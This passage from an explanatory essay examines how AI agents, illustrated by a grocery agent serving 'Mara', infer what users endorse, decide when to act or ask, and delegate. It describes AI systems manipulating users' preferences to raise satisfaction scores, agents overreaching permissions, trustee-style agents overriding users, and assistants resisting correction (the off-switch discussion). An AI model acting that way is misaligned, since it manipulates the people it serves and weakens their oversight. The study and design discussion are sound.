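Finally, the subjects saw each conflict on one screen, with the rule they had picked next to the lottery choices that broke it. They could drop the rule, change the choices, do both or leave everything alone. Across 468 conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, left the conflict in place in 37% and did something else in the rest. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards.

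Some of the unresolved conflicts may reflect fatigue. In another version of the experiment, subjects had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, so they picked more rules and faced more conflicts. They left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. If Mara's agent asked her to review all 126 of her snack orders, her answers would mostly reflect her patience rather than her preferences.

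Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the data and found that the main result depends on the axiom. They gave less weight to people with many violations and accounted for similarities among each person's decisions. People still revised their choices to fit an axiom more often than to fit its opposite, but the difference was clear for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the second, someone who picks crisps over fruit and a frozen meal should still pick crisps over fruit when the meal sells out.

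For some of the other axioms, there is too little data to show much. When people broke the consistency axiom, which requires them to make the same choice each time, they changed their lottery choices in 79% of cases, but there were only seven violations of its opposite for comparison. Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 people, limited to irrelevant alternatives, and confirmed all three original findings with smaller effects. They suggest that people may not recognize violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out.

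### Whether the rule reveals a preference or teaches one

A person who changes her choices after seeing a rule may have wanted to follow it all along, or the rule may have persuaded her. Nielsen and Rehbeck argue that their subjects were in effect taking their own advice, because they had picked the rules before seeing any particular lotteries.

Their follow-up experiment with 500 people online makes this harder to accept for at least one rule, the independence axiom. Under this axiom, someone who prefers A to B should still prefer A after both are mixed with the same chance of C. People who had picked the axiom and then broken it changed their lotteries to fit it 31% of the time, the same rate as people who had picked and then broken the opposite rule. An agent that counted revisions as endorsement would find equal support for the axiom and its opposite.

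The online subjects also took a test of how readily they question an intuitive answer. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit the independence rule about twice as often as they dropped the rule (36% versus 17%). Those who scored above average did each about equally often. The lower scorers may have needed the rule more, or they may have been easier to influence. One participant switched every choice that conflicted with the rule and reported that those choices had been the hardest to make. In a case like that, the person may have had no settled preference that the rule could reveal.

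People often change their minds for good reasons by learning a principle and then adopting it. If Mara reads "no crisps after ten," likes the idea and adopts it, the agent has a new instruction to follow, but it can't conclude from this that her previous 90 orders were mistakes.

### Giving people a reason to keep the conflict

The way a screen presents a conflict can also favor the rule. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, ask whether people who break the axioms would want to delegate their choices to someone who decides rationally. Their experiment presented the axioms as "choice assistants" that could choose for the subject, left out the silly opposites that might make the axioms look good, and used lotteries that people might have a reason to choose "wrongly." In one pair, a random draw determines what each lottery pays:

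| Chance of the draw | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries pay €30 with a 20% chance. Lottery 1 pays €9 with a 42% chance and lottery 2 pays €9 with a 38% chance, so the axioms require choosing lottery 1. But someone who chooses lottery 1 has a 20% chance of getting nothing when lottery 2 would have paid €30. A person who expects to strongly regret that outcome might choose lottery 2 and not consider it a mistake.

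At the end, subjects reviewed all their choices for each axiom, including choices that followed it. In the 2026 revision of the paper, Herweg and colleagues count a violation as a mistake if the person later endorsed the axiom and changed their choices to fit it, and as intentional if the person rejected the axiom and kept breaking it. The 237 subjects in the main analysis each faced four axioms, which gives 948 cases. In 59% of these there was no violation, and 16% were unclear. Of the remaining 240 cases, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

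That nearly reverses Nielsen and Rehbeck's conclusion. The two experiments used different lotteries, displays and definitions, so they don't directly contradict each other, although the 2024 version reports that its findings also hold under Nielsen and Rehbeck's method of analysis. People probably defend a choice more often when the screen shows them a reason for it. But the screen may also give them a reason they didn't already have, so the same doubt about teaching applies.

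Subjects' willingness to delegate varied a great deal with the rule the assistant would apply. At the start, 83% wanted an assistant that would always avoid the lottery with the worse odds, but only 40% wanted one that applied branch independence, which tells people to ignore a payoff that two lotteries share. The subjects who wanted an assistant broke its rule in 41% of cases, and those who didn't want one did so in 39%. Herweg and colleagues could therefore infer almost nothing from inconsistent choices about who wanted help. Mara's agent shouldn't take her changing orders as a sign that she wants it to make her choices consistent.

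If the agent shows Mara the conflict between her stated goal and her purchases, it should include the case for each side. "You said you want to eat better, and you bought 90 bags of crisps" invites an apology. If Mara told the agent in May that a bag of crisps was the best part of a long day, the agent could add that.

The agent could save time by asking Mara how confident she is in each choice and treating low confidence as a sign of a mistake. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues tested that idea in *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (2026), using experiments with more than 4,000 people. They found that people often report low confidence for reasons unrelated to having chosen badly. Some weren't sure the lottery would pay off, some were nearly indifferent between the options, and others couldn't say what ought to matter. Testing people for specific misunderstandings was more reliable but missed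 a substantial share of clearly improvable choices. If Mara says she is "60% sure" about the crisps, the agent should ask what she is unsure of.

### When more use means less value

Companies have far more data on what people use than on what they endorse, and heavy use isn't always a sign of approval. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how even a company that only wants its users to be happy can mistake one for the other. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest finishes it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping the host would move the bowl. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably be fine.

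Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a deliberate self. Suppose Mara is watching short videos. After each one, her deliberate self would still get something out of another with probability q. With probability p, the video grabs her impulsive self and she watches the next one without thinking. Her deliberate self decides whether to leave only when her impulsive self isn't in control. It also decides whether to open the app, knowing what is likely to happen if she does.

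Let v be the average value of a video she still wants and w the value of what she could do with the time instead. In the basic model, if she opens the app, we can calculate:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − w)/(1 − q) − w·p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the videos she wants. The second covers those she watches after she has had enough, which have no value to her and take up her time. Suppose v is 2 and w is 1.

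| q | p | Average videos per session | Average net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | −4 |

Starting from the top row, the company can lengthen Mara's sessions by offering videos that stay worthwhile for longer, which raises q and makes her better off, or videos that are harder to stop watching, which raises p and makes her worse off. A test that measured only session length would count both changes as improvements. In the bottom row, her deliberate self foresees a loss and doesn't open the app, so her use falls from a long session to none. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

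In the model, the deliberate self's preferences are the real ones, which Sugden would dispute. But the model's main lesson holds whether or not eating crisps is a lapse. If some changes raise both use and endorsement and others raise only use, the agent needs evidence other than use to tell them apart. An agent that reorders crisps whenever the cupboard is empty is like the host refilling the bowl. Mara may eat more crisps because they are always there, and the agent would then record a stronger preference.

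Some of that other evidence comes from the limits people set on their own future behavior. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), a randomized experiment with smartphone users, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let some people limit their future screen time, and those people used their phones substantially less. People who were temporarily paid to use social media less still used it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly habit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure depends on their economic model, but a limit that people choose and then keep is stronger evidence than a complaint about screen time.

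Ratings are another source of evidence about what people endorse. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts Twitter's algorithm selected for engagement, meaning clicks, likes and shares, with the newest posts from the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed people more political posts that expressed anger and hostility, and users didn't prefer the political posts it picked. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the anger, but it may also have shown them more content they already agreed with. So ratings can correct some of the errors in engagement data, but they have their own biases.

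### How an agent can produce the endorsement it measures

Suppose Mara's agent asks her every month how happy she is with her groceries and tries to raise her score. It could do this by buying better food, but also by telling her that crisps are fine in moderation, asking just after she has had a snack, or gradually lowering her expectations. An agent that learned only from the score would have no reason to prefer buying better food.

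*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a similar case. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is sincerely content, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

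Carroll and colleagues analyze such cases with a model in which the way a person evaluates outcomes can change over time, and the AI's actions can affect that change. In another of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first time, he hates it, which scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing scores +100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, the total is −100 after one showing, 0 after two and +100 after three. Over three or more showings, the system gets the highest total by converting him, although at the start he would have wanted it never to show him such material.

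Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways a designer could choose between Bob's judgment before the change and his judgment after it, and they find problems with all of them.

| Whose preferences the AI tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It pays to make the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections to the influence no longer count |
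| The person's at the start | The AI holds the person to views they may have outgrown |
| Those the person would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help the person improve on them, and may still influence the person badly |
| The person's at each moment, with no effect on how they develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's right now, ignoring the future | Some harmful influence pays off at once, as with clickbait |
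| One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| Every set the person could come to have, each of which must do at least as well as if the AI did nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Even sticking to the preferences Mara had at the start can lead to unwelcome change. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he lives as a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps pushing him because his earlier self wanted it to.

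We can't tell from the scores alone which change is legitimate, because the same scores can fit very different situations. Bob's scores would fit someone who dreads exercise for the first week and then loves it. Most people would call that influence good if the person had asked for help getting fit, but many would object if an app had tricked them into it. The scores don't include what the person agreed to or how the agent changed their mind, and both matter.

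Even an honest question can change the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence from psychology and economics that people form many of their preferences while choosing, talking and using tools. For instance, people favor a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although both give the same information. After a choice, people also tend to value what they picked more and what they rejected less, especially if their initial preference was weak. So if Mara approves a basket on Sunday and rates it highly on Wednesday, her rating may be high partly because she approved it.

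Kanwal and Tran therefore want designers to govern how AI systems influence preferences over time, not just satisfy existing preferences. They would require limits on manipulation and that people endorse the changes on reflection. This aim is sensible, but it brings back the original difficulty, because a system that can influence what Mara wants may also influence what she endorses on reflection.

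Abram Demski makes a related argument against maximizing endorsement in the essay *Legitimate Deliberation*. If an AI system predicts very well what people will endorse and searches for whatever they would endorse most, Demski expects the option it finds to exploit some flaw in how people decide what to endorse. The argument is informal, but an example shows why it is plausible. Suppose Mara's agent can describe a basket in a thousand ways. Most honest descriptions would get her approval about 80% of the time, and one misleading description would get it 99% of the time. The more descriptions the agent considers, the more likely it is to find the misleading one.

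Demski instead treats endorsement as an imperfect sign of legitimacy, the essay's term for the quality of the reasoning and process behind a judgment. On this view, an AI system should give no weight to approval it got by manipulating people, even if it can predict that approval perfectly. Society already makes some distinctions like this, for example when courts refuse to enforce contracts that people signed while drunk. One reader replied to the essay that people also hold conflicting ideas of what is legitimate. That seems right, so a designer can't write a complete definition of manipulation into Mara's agent. But the agent can still avoid clear cases of manipulation, and a designer can build a test that doesn't reward them.

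### Keeping the agent's influence out of the test

To detect its own influence, the agent needs to know what Mara would think if it had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues define influence as the difference between how a person's preferences develop with the AI and how they would have developed without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, but a company could estimate the average difference. It could ask all new users the same questions, make a random half of them wait three months for the agent, then ask everyone again. If the average rating of late-night snacks rises from 5 to 7 among people with the agent and from 5 to 6 among those still waiting, the agent has added about one point.

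That one-point rise could come from persuasion or from useful information. A third group could get the same facts about snacks without the agent's recommendations. If its ratings also rise to 7, the facts alone are enough to explain the change. If they stay at 6, something else about the agent caused the rise, perhaps the reassuring messages or the steady supply of crisps.

None of this shows what happened to Mara in particular. For her, the agent should save her own words from before it placed its first order. It could also stop making suggestions for a few randomly chosen weeks and ask her then, although earlier suggestions may still be affecting her.

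The agent also shouldn't control the questions. If it can choose when to ask, it may learn that Mara answers most favorably right after a snack. The designer should fix the wording and schedule in advance, with some questions on weeknights and some on weekends, so that the result doesn't depend on a single mood. She should be able to answer that she likes both the crisps and the resolution to avoid them, and that she doesn't want to choose.

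The designer should include some questions to check whether she would agree to anything. Nielsen and Rehbeck used opposite rules for this, but a silly alternative makes the real one look better, as Herweg and colleagues point out. The designer could instead show each person one of two reasonable proposals, chosen at random, such as "no crisps after ten" and "crisps on weeknights are fine." If people accept the two at about the same rate, their acceptance is very weak evidence of what they endorse.

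Once the agent learns from Mara's ratings, it has an incentive to influence the ratings themselves. The designer could withhold some of her answers from the agent and use them only for checking, preferably answers to questions the agent has never seen. If the scores it learns from keep rising while the withheld scores stay flat, the agent has probably learned to get good scores without buying anything she likes better.

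Mara's earlier and later views may still differ, and no test can decide which should count. She can settle part of this in advance by telling the agent what kinds of influence she welcomes. She might welcome news about new vegetables but not reassurance about crisps. If her views shift anyway, the agent should show her what she said in January, what she says now, and what it bought and told her in between. She might be annoyed to learn that it sent her eleven cheerful messages about snacking. If she isn't, and still wants the crisps after a few weeks without the messages, the agent has much better evidence that she endorses the choice.

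## Deciding whether to act, ask or do nothing

It may take the agent weeks to find out whether Mara endorses her preference for late-night crisps. Before then, at eleven on a Tuesday night, it still has to choose whether to order them, ask her or do nothing.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes an early program that chose whether to act, ask or do nothing. LookOut, a Microsoft research project, read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was in a middle range, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment when it was high. Horvitz found the boundaries between these ranges by comparing the expected value of each option, and the same method gives a rule for Mara's agent.

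### When a question is worth asking

Suppose Mara has authorized her agent to buy groceries, and it is considering one order. She endorses the order with probability p. If she does, she gains b, and if she doesn't, she loses L. A question costs her c in time and attention. Assume for now that her answer always reveals whether she endorses the order, and that the agent follows it. If doing nothing counts as zero, the expected values are:

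acting = p·b − (1 − p)·L

asking = p·b − c

Asking is better than doing nothing when p·b is more than c. In that case, acting without asking is better still only if (1 − p)·L is less than c. The gain b doesn't affect this second comparison because Mara gets the orders she wants either way. Asking only protects her from orders she doesn't want, and (1 − p)·L is her average loss from those.

If asking costs $0.50 (c) and a wrong action costs $20 (L), the agent should act without asking only if its probability of being right (p) is above 97.5%, which is a lot to expect of an inference from behavior. If p is 0.74, the match rate Ellis and Huang got from an agent that had seen a person's choices, L must be under about $1.92. The agent therefore shouldn't buy a $3 bag of crisps without asking if the person couldn't return it.

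The table shows what the agent should do at each value of p if a wanted order is worth $2 to Mara and a question costs her $0.50.

| Loss from an unwanted order | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | below 25% | 25% to 50% | above 50% |
| $3 | below 25% | 25% to 83% | above 83% |
| $20 | below 25% | 25% to 97.5% | above 97.5% |

A designer who wants the agent to ask fewer questions can therefore reduce the harm its mistakes do instead of improving its predictions. If Mara can cancel the crisps with one tap, an unwanted order might cost her $1 instead of $3, and the agent can act when the probability that she wants them is 50%. The agent can also do part of the task. When LookOut couldn't determine which day a meeting was on, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Mara's agent could put the crisps in her basket and leave the checkout to her.

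*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives language-model agents a more general version of the rule, which covers questions with more than two answers. The agent estimates how good its best action would be if it acted now, and how good its best action would be, on average, if it heard the answer first. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In one test, the agent saw five rounds of a person's flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights the person would prefer, with the option of asking first. Across four kinds of task, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Some of those alternatives kept asking until the model's confidence passed a fixed level, which ignores how serious a mistake would be. But the language model estimated the probabilities and imagined the person's replies itself,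 so the method depends on how accurate those estimates are.

The cost of a question also varies. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent can search old records for an answer, get on with other work, or ask. The paper proves that scoring each agent's question separately doesn't always give the best order, because each question delays the others. If Mara also has an AI agent booking travel at a fare that expires at midnight, a question about crisps at 11:50 could make her miss the fare and cost her far more than 50 cents. The grocery agent could search her messages first, and withdraw its question if it finds the answer before she replies.

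Someone also has to choose c and L. A company that earns more when Mara buys more has a reason to set c high and L low. LookOut let users enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly. Few shoppers want to think in probabilities, but Mara could say, "Ask me about anything over $10 and anything I've never bought."

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats a $20 loss the same way whether or not Mara can undo it. If the agent waits, it can usually still place the order tomorrow, when it may know more. Once it buys a nonrefundable ticket, it can't undo the purchase based on what it learns later. The rule leaves out this advantage of waiting because it assigns doing nothing a value of zero.

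L is also an average, so an estimate of it can miss a rare disaster. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 unwanted snacks cost Mara $3 each, and the other one contains peanuts and puts a guest in hospital, which costs $20,000. The average loss is about $23. After 200 such mistakes, an agent would have an 82% chance of having seen only $3 losses, so it would probably estimate L at $3. For purchases that are dangerous or hard to reverse, always requiring the agent to ask is safer than relying on an estimate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, similarly suggests stronger warnings or additional confirmation for such actions.

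The rule leaves out losses to other people. An agent could book tables at three restaurants so that Mara can choose on the night, then cancel two at the last minute. She might be delighted, but two restaurants would have empty tables. Asking her first wouldn't protect the restaurants, because she would say yes. The agent needs separate limits on what it may do to others, especially if it votes on her behalf.

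The rule is also sensitive to errors in p. If the agent estimates 98% when p is actually 90%, it will take a $20 risk without asking. That costs Mara $2 per order on average, to save her a 50-cent question. Overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out, because the agent acts without asking on the orders where its estimate is highest, and many of those estimates are too high. To be 95% confident that p is above 97.5%, a designer would need to see about 119 similar orders in a row that Mara endorsed. A match rate can't replace this check, because it measures how often the agent correctly predicts her choices, and she may not endorse all of them.

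Finally, the rule counts only outcomes, so it gives no weight to the wrong of acting without permission. It's better for the agent to check for permission first and apply the rule only within its mandate. As *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) puts it, "A mandate is not only an inferred preference." Without a mandate for the purchase, the agent's only options are to ask or do nothing. We could instead add a penalty w to the rule whenever the agent acts without authority, even if Mara likes the result. Acting would then be better than asking only if (1 − p)·L + w were less than c, and any w of 50 cents or more would rule it out. But the agent could then trade permission against convenience, and if a designer set w at 10 cents, it would sometimes act without permission.

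### Careless approval

The rule depends on Mara's answer showing what she endorses, but she may tap "yes" without reading. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment with agents that tried to go beyond their task. In one group, participants saw permission prompts for 238 overreaching actions and approved 96, about 40%.

Suppose that, when asked, Mara approves every order she endorses and 40% of those she doesn't. Asking then prevents only 60% of the unwanted orders, so acting without asking is better when 0.6·(1 − p)·L is less than c, where p is the probability that she endorses the order, L is the loss from an unwanted order and c is the cost of asking. If L is $20 and c is $0.50, the agent may act without asking when p is above about 95.8%, compared with 97.5% if she rejected every unwanted order. The less carefully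 she reads the questions, the more the agent may do without asking her. The arithmetic is right, but the designer should respond by making the questions better, because otherwise a company could give its agent more freedom by writing confusing prompts.

Some approval prompts leave out what the person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files. In 31 of them, the prompt was uninformative. For example, it showed a command to run a script but not what the script would do. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, the actions were approved automatically. Some users had turned on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Unnecessary questions can therefore waste the person's time and may also lead them to stop reading the important ones or turn them all off.

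Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic says this suggests that review can become habitual, but also that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The designer of a shopping agent could test whether people read its prompts by occasionally including an item they have said they don't want and seeing whether they remove it. People should agree to such tests beforehand, and the agent must not buy the item if they miss it.

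### Overriding the person for their own good

So far, the agent has tried to do what Mara endorses. A fourth option is to override what she seems to want because something else would be better for her. For example, the agent might order fruit even though it is 90% sure that she would approve the crisps.

Political theorists have long debated the same choice for elected representatives. They use "delegate" more narrowly than is usual in this subject, to mean a representative who does what the voters want, while a "trustee" follows his own judgment. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would be betraying them.

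Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2026), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the delegate and trustee roles in simulated votes on American policy. They had a language model write biographies of 100 imaginary voters. In the delegate condition, a model predicted how each voter would vote. In the trustee condition, it estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for that voter in the short and long term. A formula then weighted the estimates and picked the vote with the higher total. The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without mentioning any voter.

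On contested policies, giving more weight to the long term moved the votes towards the model's own view. The share of votes that matched the model's view rose from 57% in the delegate condition to 72% in the trustee condition with Claude Sonnet, and from 63% to 83% with GPT-4o. Averaged across four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Agreement with the models rose from 19% to 62% among Republican voters but fell from 92% to 86% among Democrats.

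On five topics where experts largely agree, including vaccination and carbon emissions, trustee votes generally moved towards the expert position. Support for restricting emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues conclude that trustees do better on well-understood issues but are more biased on others.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. On every settled issue, each model already agreed with the experts, so votes that moved towards the expert view also moved towards the model's own. The trustee votes might reflect better reasoning about people's long-term interests, or they might reflect a bias towards the model's own view, which happened to be right. To separate these explanations, researchers would need issues on which a model disagrees with the experts. On tariffs, the smallest GPT model's votes agreed with the experts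 64% of the time as a delegate but only 3% as a trustee, apparently because its answers depended on how the question was phrased. The voters were also imaginary, so nobody could check whether any vote served them.

The choice between crisps and fruit involves both kinds of issue. Experts agree that fruit is healthier, but not on how much Mara should value her health against a treat at the end of a long day. An agent that orders fruit for her own good is relying on experts for which food is healthier, and probably on its model's default for how much that should matter to her.

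Mara can still make her agent a trustee for some purposes, such as choosing her energy tariff or enforcing a block on late-night crisps. Fulay and colleagues argue that any move towards the trustee role should be explicit to the user. If Mara hasn't given it that role, the agent can tell her it thinks the crisps are a bad idea and then follow her answer. If it sends fruit without telling her, she gets the wrong food and may not learn why.

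### What people want to hand over

The rule also assumes that if Mara endorses an order, she is happy for the agent to place it. But people may want the result of a task and still want to do some of it themselves.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks, from booking travel to getting support when distressed. Each person considered one task from each of nine areas of life and said how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

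| Amount of the task | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| A little | 17.7% |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% |
| A lot | 25.8% |
| The entire amount | 15.0% |

People were most willing to hand over travel and communication to AI, and least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support, where 32% of answers were "none." They wanted more automation for tasks where they trusted the AI more or expected to save money, and less where they worried that automation would make life less fulfilling. For example, someone who enjoys choosing fruit could miss doing it even if the agent chose perfectly.

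Wheeler and colleagues conclude that many people will let AI do much of the work if they keep the final decision. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment." This arrangement is sensible and fits the rule well, because the agent can search on its own and ask only before committing the user to something.

The evidence that many people want this is mixed, though. When participants described how they would like the AI to do a task, 48% of those who gave usable answers wanted it to carry out the task or produce the result itself. Only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. The survey didn't ask about that right directly, and some of the others may have taken it for granted, so the low figure doesn't show that they would give it up. The participants were also unusually familiar with AI and were judging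 hypothetical agents. A designer should ask each user where they want to make the final decision instead of assuming.

### How much an approval proves

If people should keep the final decision, it matters how well they can judge their agents. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents that represented their home energy preferences. Each person filled in a survey, corrected a description that a language model had written from it, and compared the agent's answers with their own in three scenarios. If the answers differed much, Fell updated the description and ran the test again. Later, the people and their agents separately answered questions about new scenarios.

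Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But on the new questions, agreement between people and their agents about whether to support a proposal ranged from almost none to complete. The agents' answers were more alike than the people's, expressed strong views more often, and were never "neither." One proposal would slow electric car charging when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favor and the person was against.

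Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine." People had seen their agents corrected until the answers looked right, and may have valued the agents because they had helped to make them. They may also have recognized themselves in flattering general statements, as people do with horoscopes. Some preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds to match it.

The study was small, and everyone in it helped to design an agent, so it can't show that helping caused the trust. People also answer unfamiliar questions inconsistently, which would produce some disagreement even with a perfect agent. But the study does show that people can be confident in an agent without knowing how it will answer new questions. All 12 participants at first wanted an agent that would advise them and act only with explicit permission. Requiring permission would protect them less than they might expect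 if they trusted the advice too much.

An approval should raise the agent's estimate less if Mara often approves things she doesn't endorse. Suppose the agent puts the probability p that she endorses the order at 74% before asking, and she approves everything she endorses and 40% of what she doesn't. A "yes" raises p to 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.26 × 0.4), or about 88%. A "no" is far more informative and lowers p to zero, because she never refuses an order she endorses. If she instead approved everything, a "yes" would leave p at 74%.

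The user's approval still authorizes the purchase, as long as the prompt was honest and clear. But the agent should treat her "yes" as weak evidence of what she wants, and as even weaker evidence that it understands her in general. It should give more weight to her corrections and to her answers to questions unlike the ones it learned from.

### Why uncertainty gives an agent a reason to defer

Even an agent that cares only about outcomes has some reason to leave decisions to the person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to stop it. If the person stops bad plans and allows good ones, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot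 thinks the plan could be good or bad. In Mara's case, the advantage of waiting is the smaller of p·b and (1 − p)·L, which is also the most a question can be worth under the rule for acting or asking.

The argument depends on the person choosing well. Suppose Mara gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not she endorses the order, and that b and L are equal. Waiting is then better than acting only if e is less than 1 − p, so the agent defers only while it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

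Sometimes an agent should stop deferring to the person it is helping. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an agent that believed Mara's late orders were lapses might treat her like the toddler. An overconfident agent that thinks it is wrong 1% of the time, when it is really wrong 10% of the time, might also overrule a person who is wrong only 3% of the time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Carey's more general result that an assistant with mistaken assumptions about a person's values or rationality can resist correction even in a framework designed to prevent this.

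Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent becomes less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence justifies, because it can no longer determine which plans to propose. A designer therefore can't solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible.

The argument also assumes that the person has a preference to reveal. *The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes being unsure which ranking someone has from being unsure whether they have one. If Mara has no settled ranking of crisps and fruit, her answer on Tuesday night may create a preference instead of revealing one. The agent should still follow it, because what she eats is her decision. For the same reason, her cancel button should work no matter how sure the agent is that she wants the order.

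## Passing authority along a chain of delegates

Mara's cancel button also has to stop agents she has never heard of. Suppose she gives her agent the $40 grocery mandate, and it asks a meal-planning agent for a week of dinners. The meal-planning agent sends a shopping list to a supermarket's agent, which picks the goods and books a courier's agent to deliver them. Mara chose her own agent but not the other three.

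Mara's mandate doesn't mention other agents. Under the agency-law standard, her agent may do whatever is necessary or incidental to buying groceries. That probably includes using a courier, but it's less clear that it includes showing a meal planner six months of her late-night crisp purchases. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, that delegation transfers authority and responsibility along with the task. An agent may also be asked to find and assign other agents, which the paper calls "delegating the act of delegation itself". The mandate should state whether Mara's agent may do that.

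In liquid democracy, Ana's vote passes through Ben to Chloe because Ana chose Ben and Ben chose Chloe. Both made their choices openly and can take them back. A chain of AI agents may instead start with an agent's guess about what its user wants. If Mara had given no mandate and her agent had used her log to guess what to order, the supermarket's agent would still receive an ordinary order with a valid payment and no sign of the guess.

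### How a wish changes along the chain

Suppose Mara wants no crisps this week, and that "no" has to pass from her to her agent, then to the planner, then to the supermarket. If each link gets it right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three are right 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time. The final answer is right slightly more often, 75.6% of the time, because two errors cancel when one link turns "no" into "yes" and a later one turns it back. For n links, the final answer is right with probability

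(1 + 0.8ⁿ) / 2

which is about 66% for five links and approaches a coin toss as the chain grows.

Errors rarely cancel when there are more than two possible answers. If the agents were passing on a choice among ten foods, and each error was equally likely to produce any of the other nine, the final answer would be right 73.2% of the time. A restriction like "no peanuts" would reach the end of the chain at most 72.9% of the time, because agents usually lose a restriction by leaving it out, and the next agent can't restore a restriction it never saw.

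The result is worse if the first link is an inference. If that inference has the 74% match rate from Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, two more links, each 90% accurate, would lower the accuracy to 65%, which is no better than predicting without knowing anything about the person.

Real errors often aren't independent. If all three agents run on the same model, they may overlook the same restrictions. In the extreme case, every restriction that survives the first link also survives the others, so the chain preserves 90% of them, but no agent can catch another's mistake. Tomašev and colleagues warn that too little diversity among delegates makes their failures coincide. Later links can also be less reliable because context gets lost. If the planner passes on "no peanuts" but not that a guest is allergic, the supermarket's agent may think a nut bar is a harmless substitute. If the links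 were 90%, 80% and 70% reliable and their errors were independent, the restriction would survive only 50.4% of the time.

A wish can change as it passes from one delegate to the next, even when none of them makes an obvious error. Escoffier, Gilbert and Pass-Lanneau (2019), in *The Convergence of Iterative Delegations in Liquid Democracy in a Social Network*, imagine voters lined up by their politics, each of whom delegates to the nearest neighbor on the right. Each voter nearly agrees with that neighbor, yet the voters on the far left end up with a representative on the far right. Similarly, Mara's agent might turn "healthy dinners" into "low-calorie dinners," the planner turn that into "diet products," and the supermarket send a week of meal-replacement shakes.

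Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a delegate carries out without questioning them. When this zone is wide, each agent in a long chain acts as an "unthinking router", and small misunderstandings spread. The researchers want an agent to stop when a request is permitted but ambiguous, and then challenge whoever sent it or ask a person.

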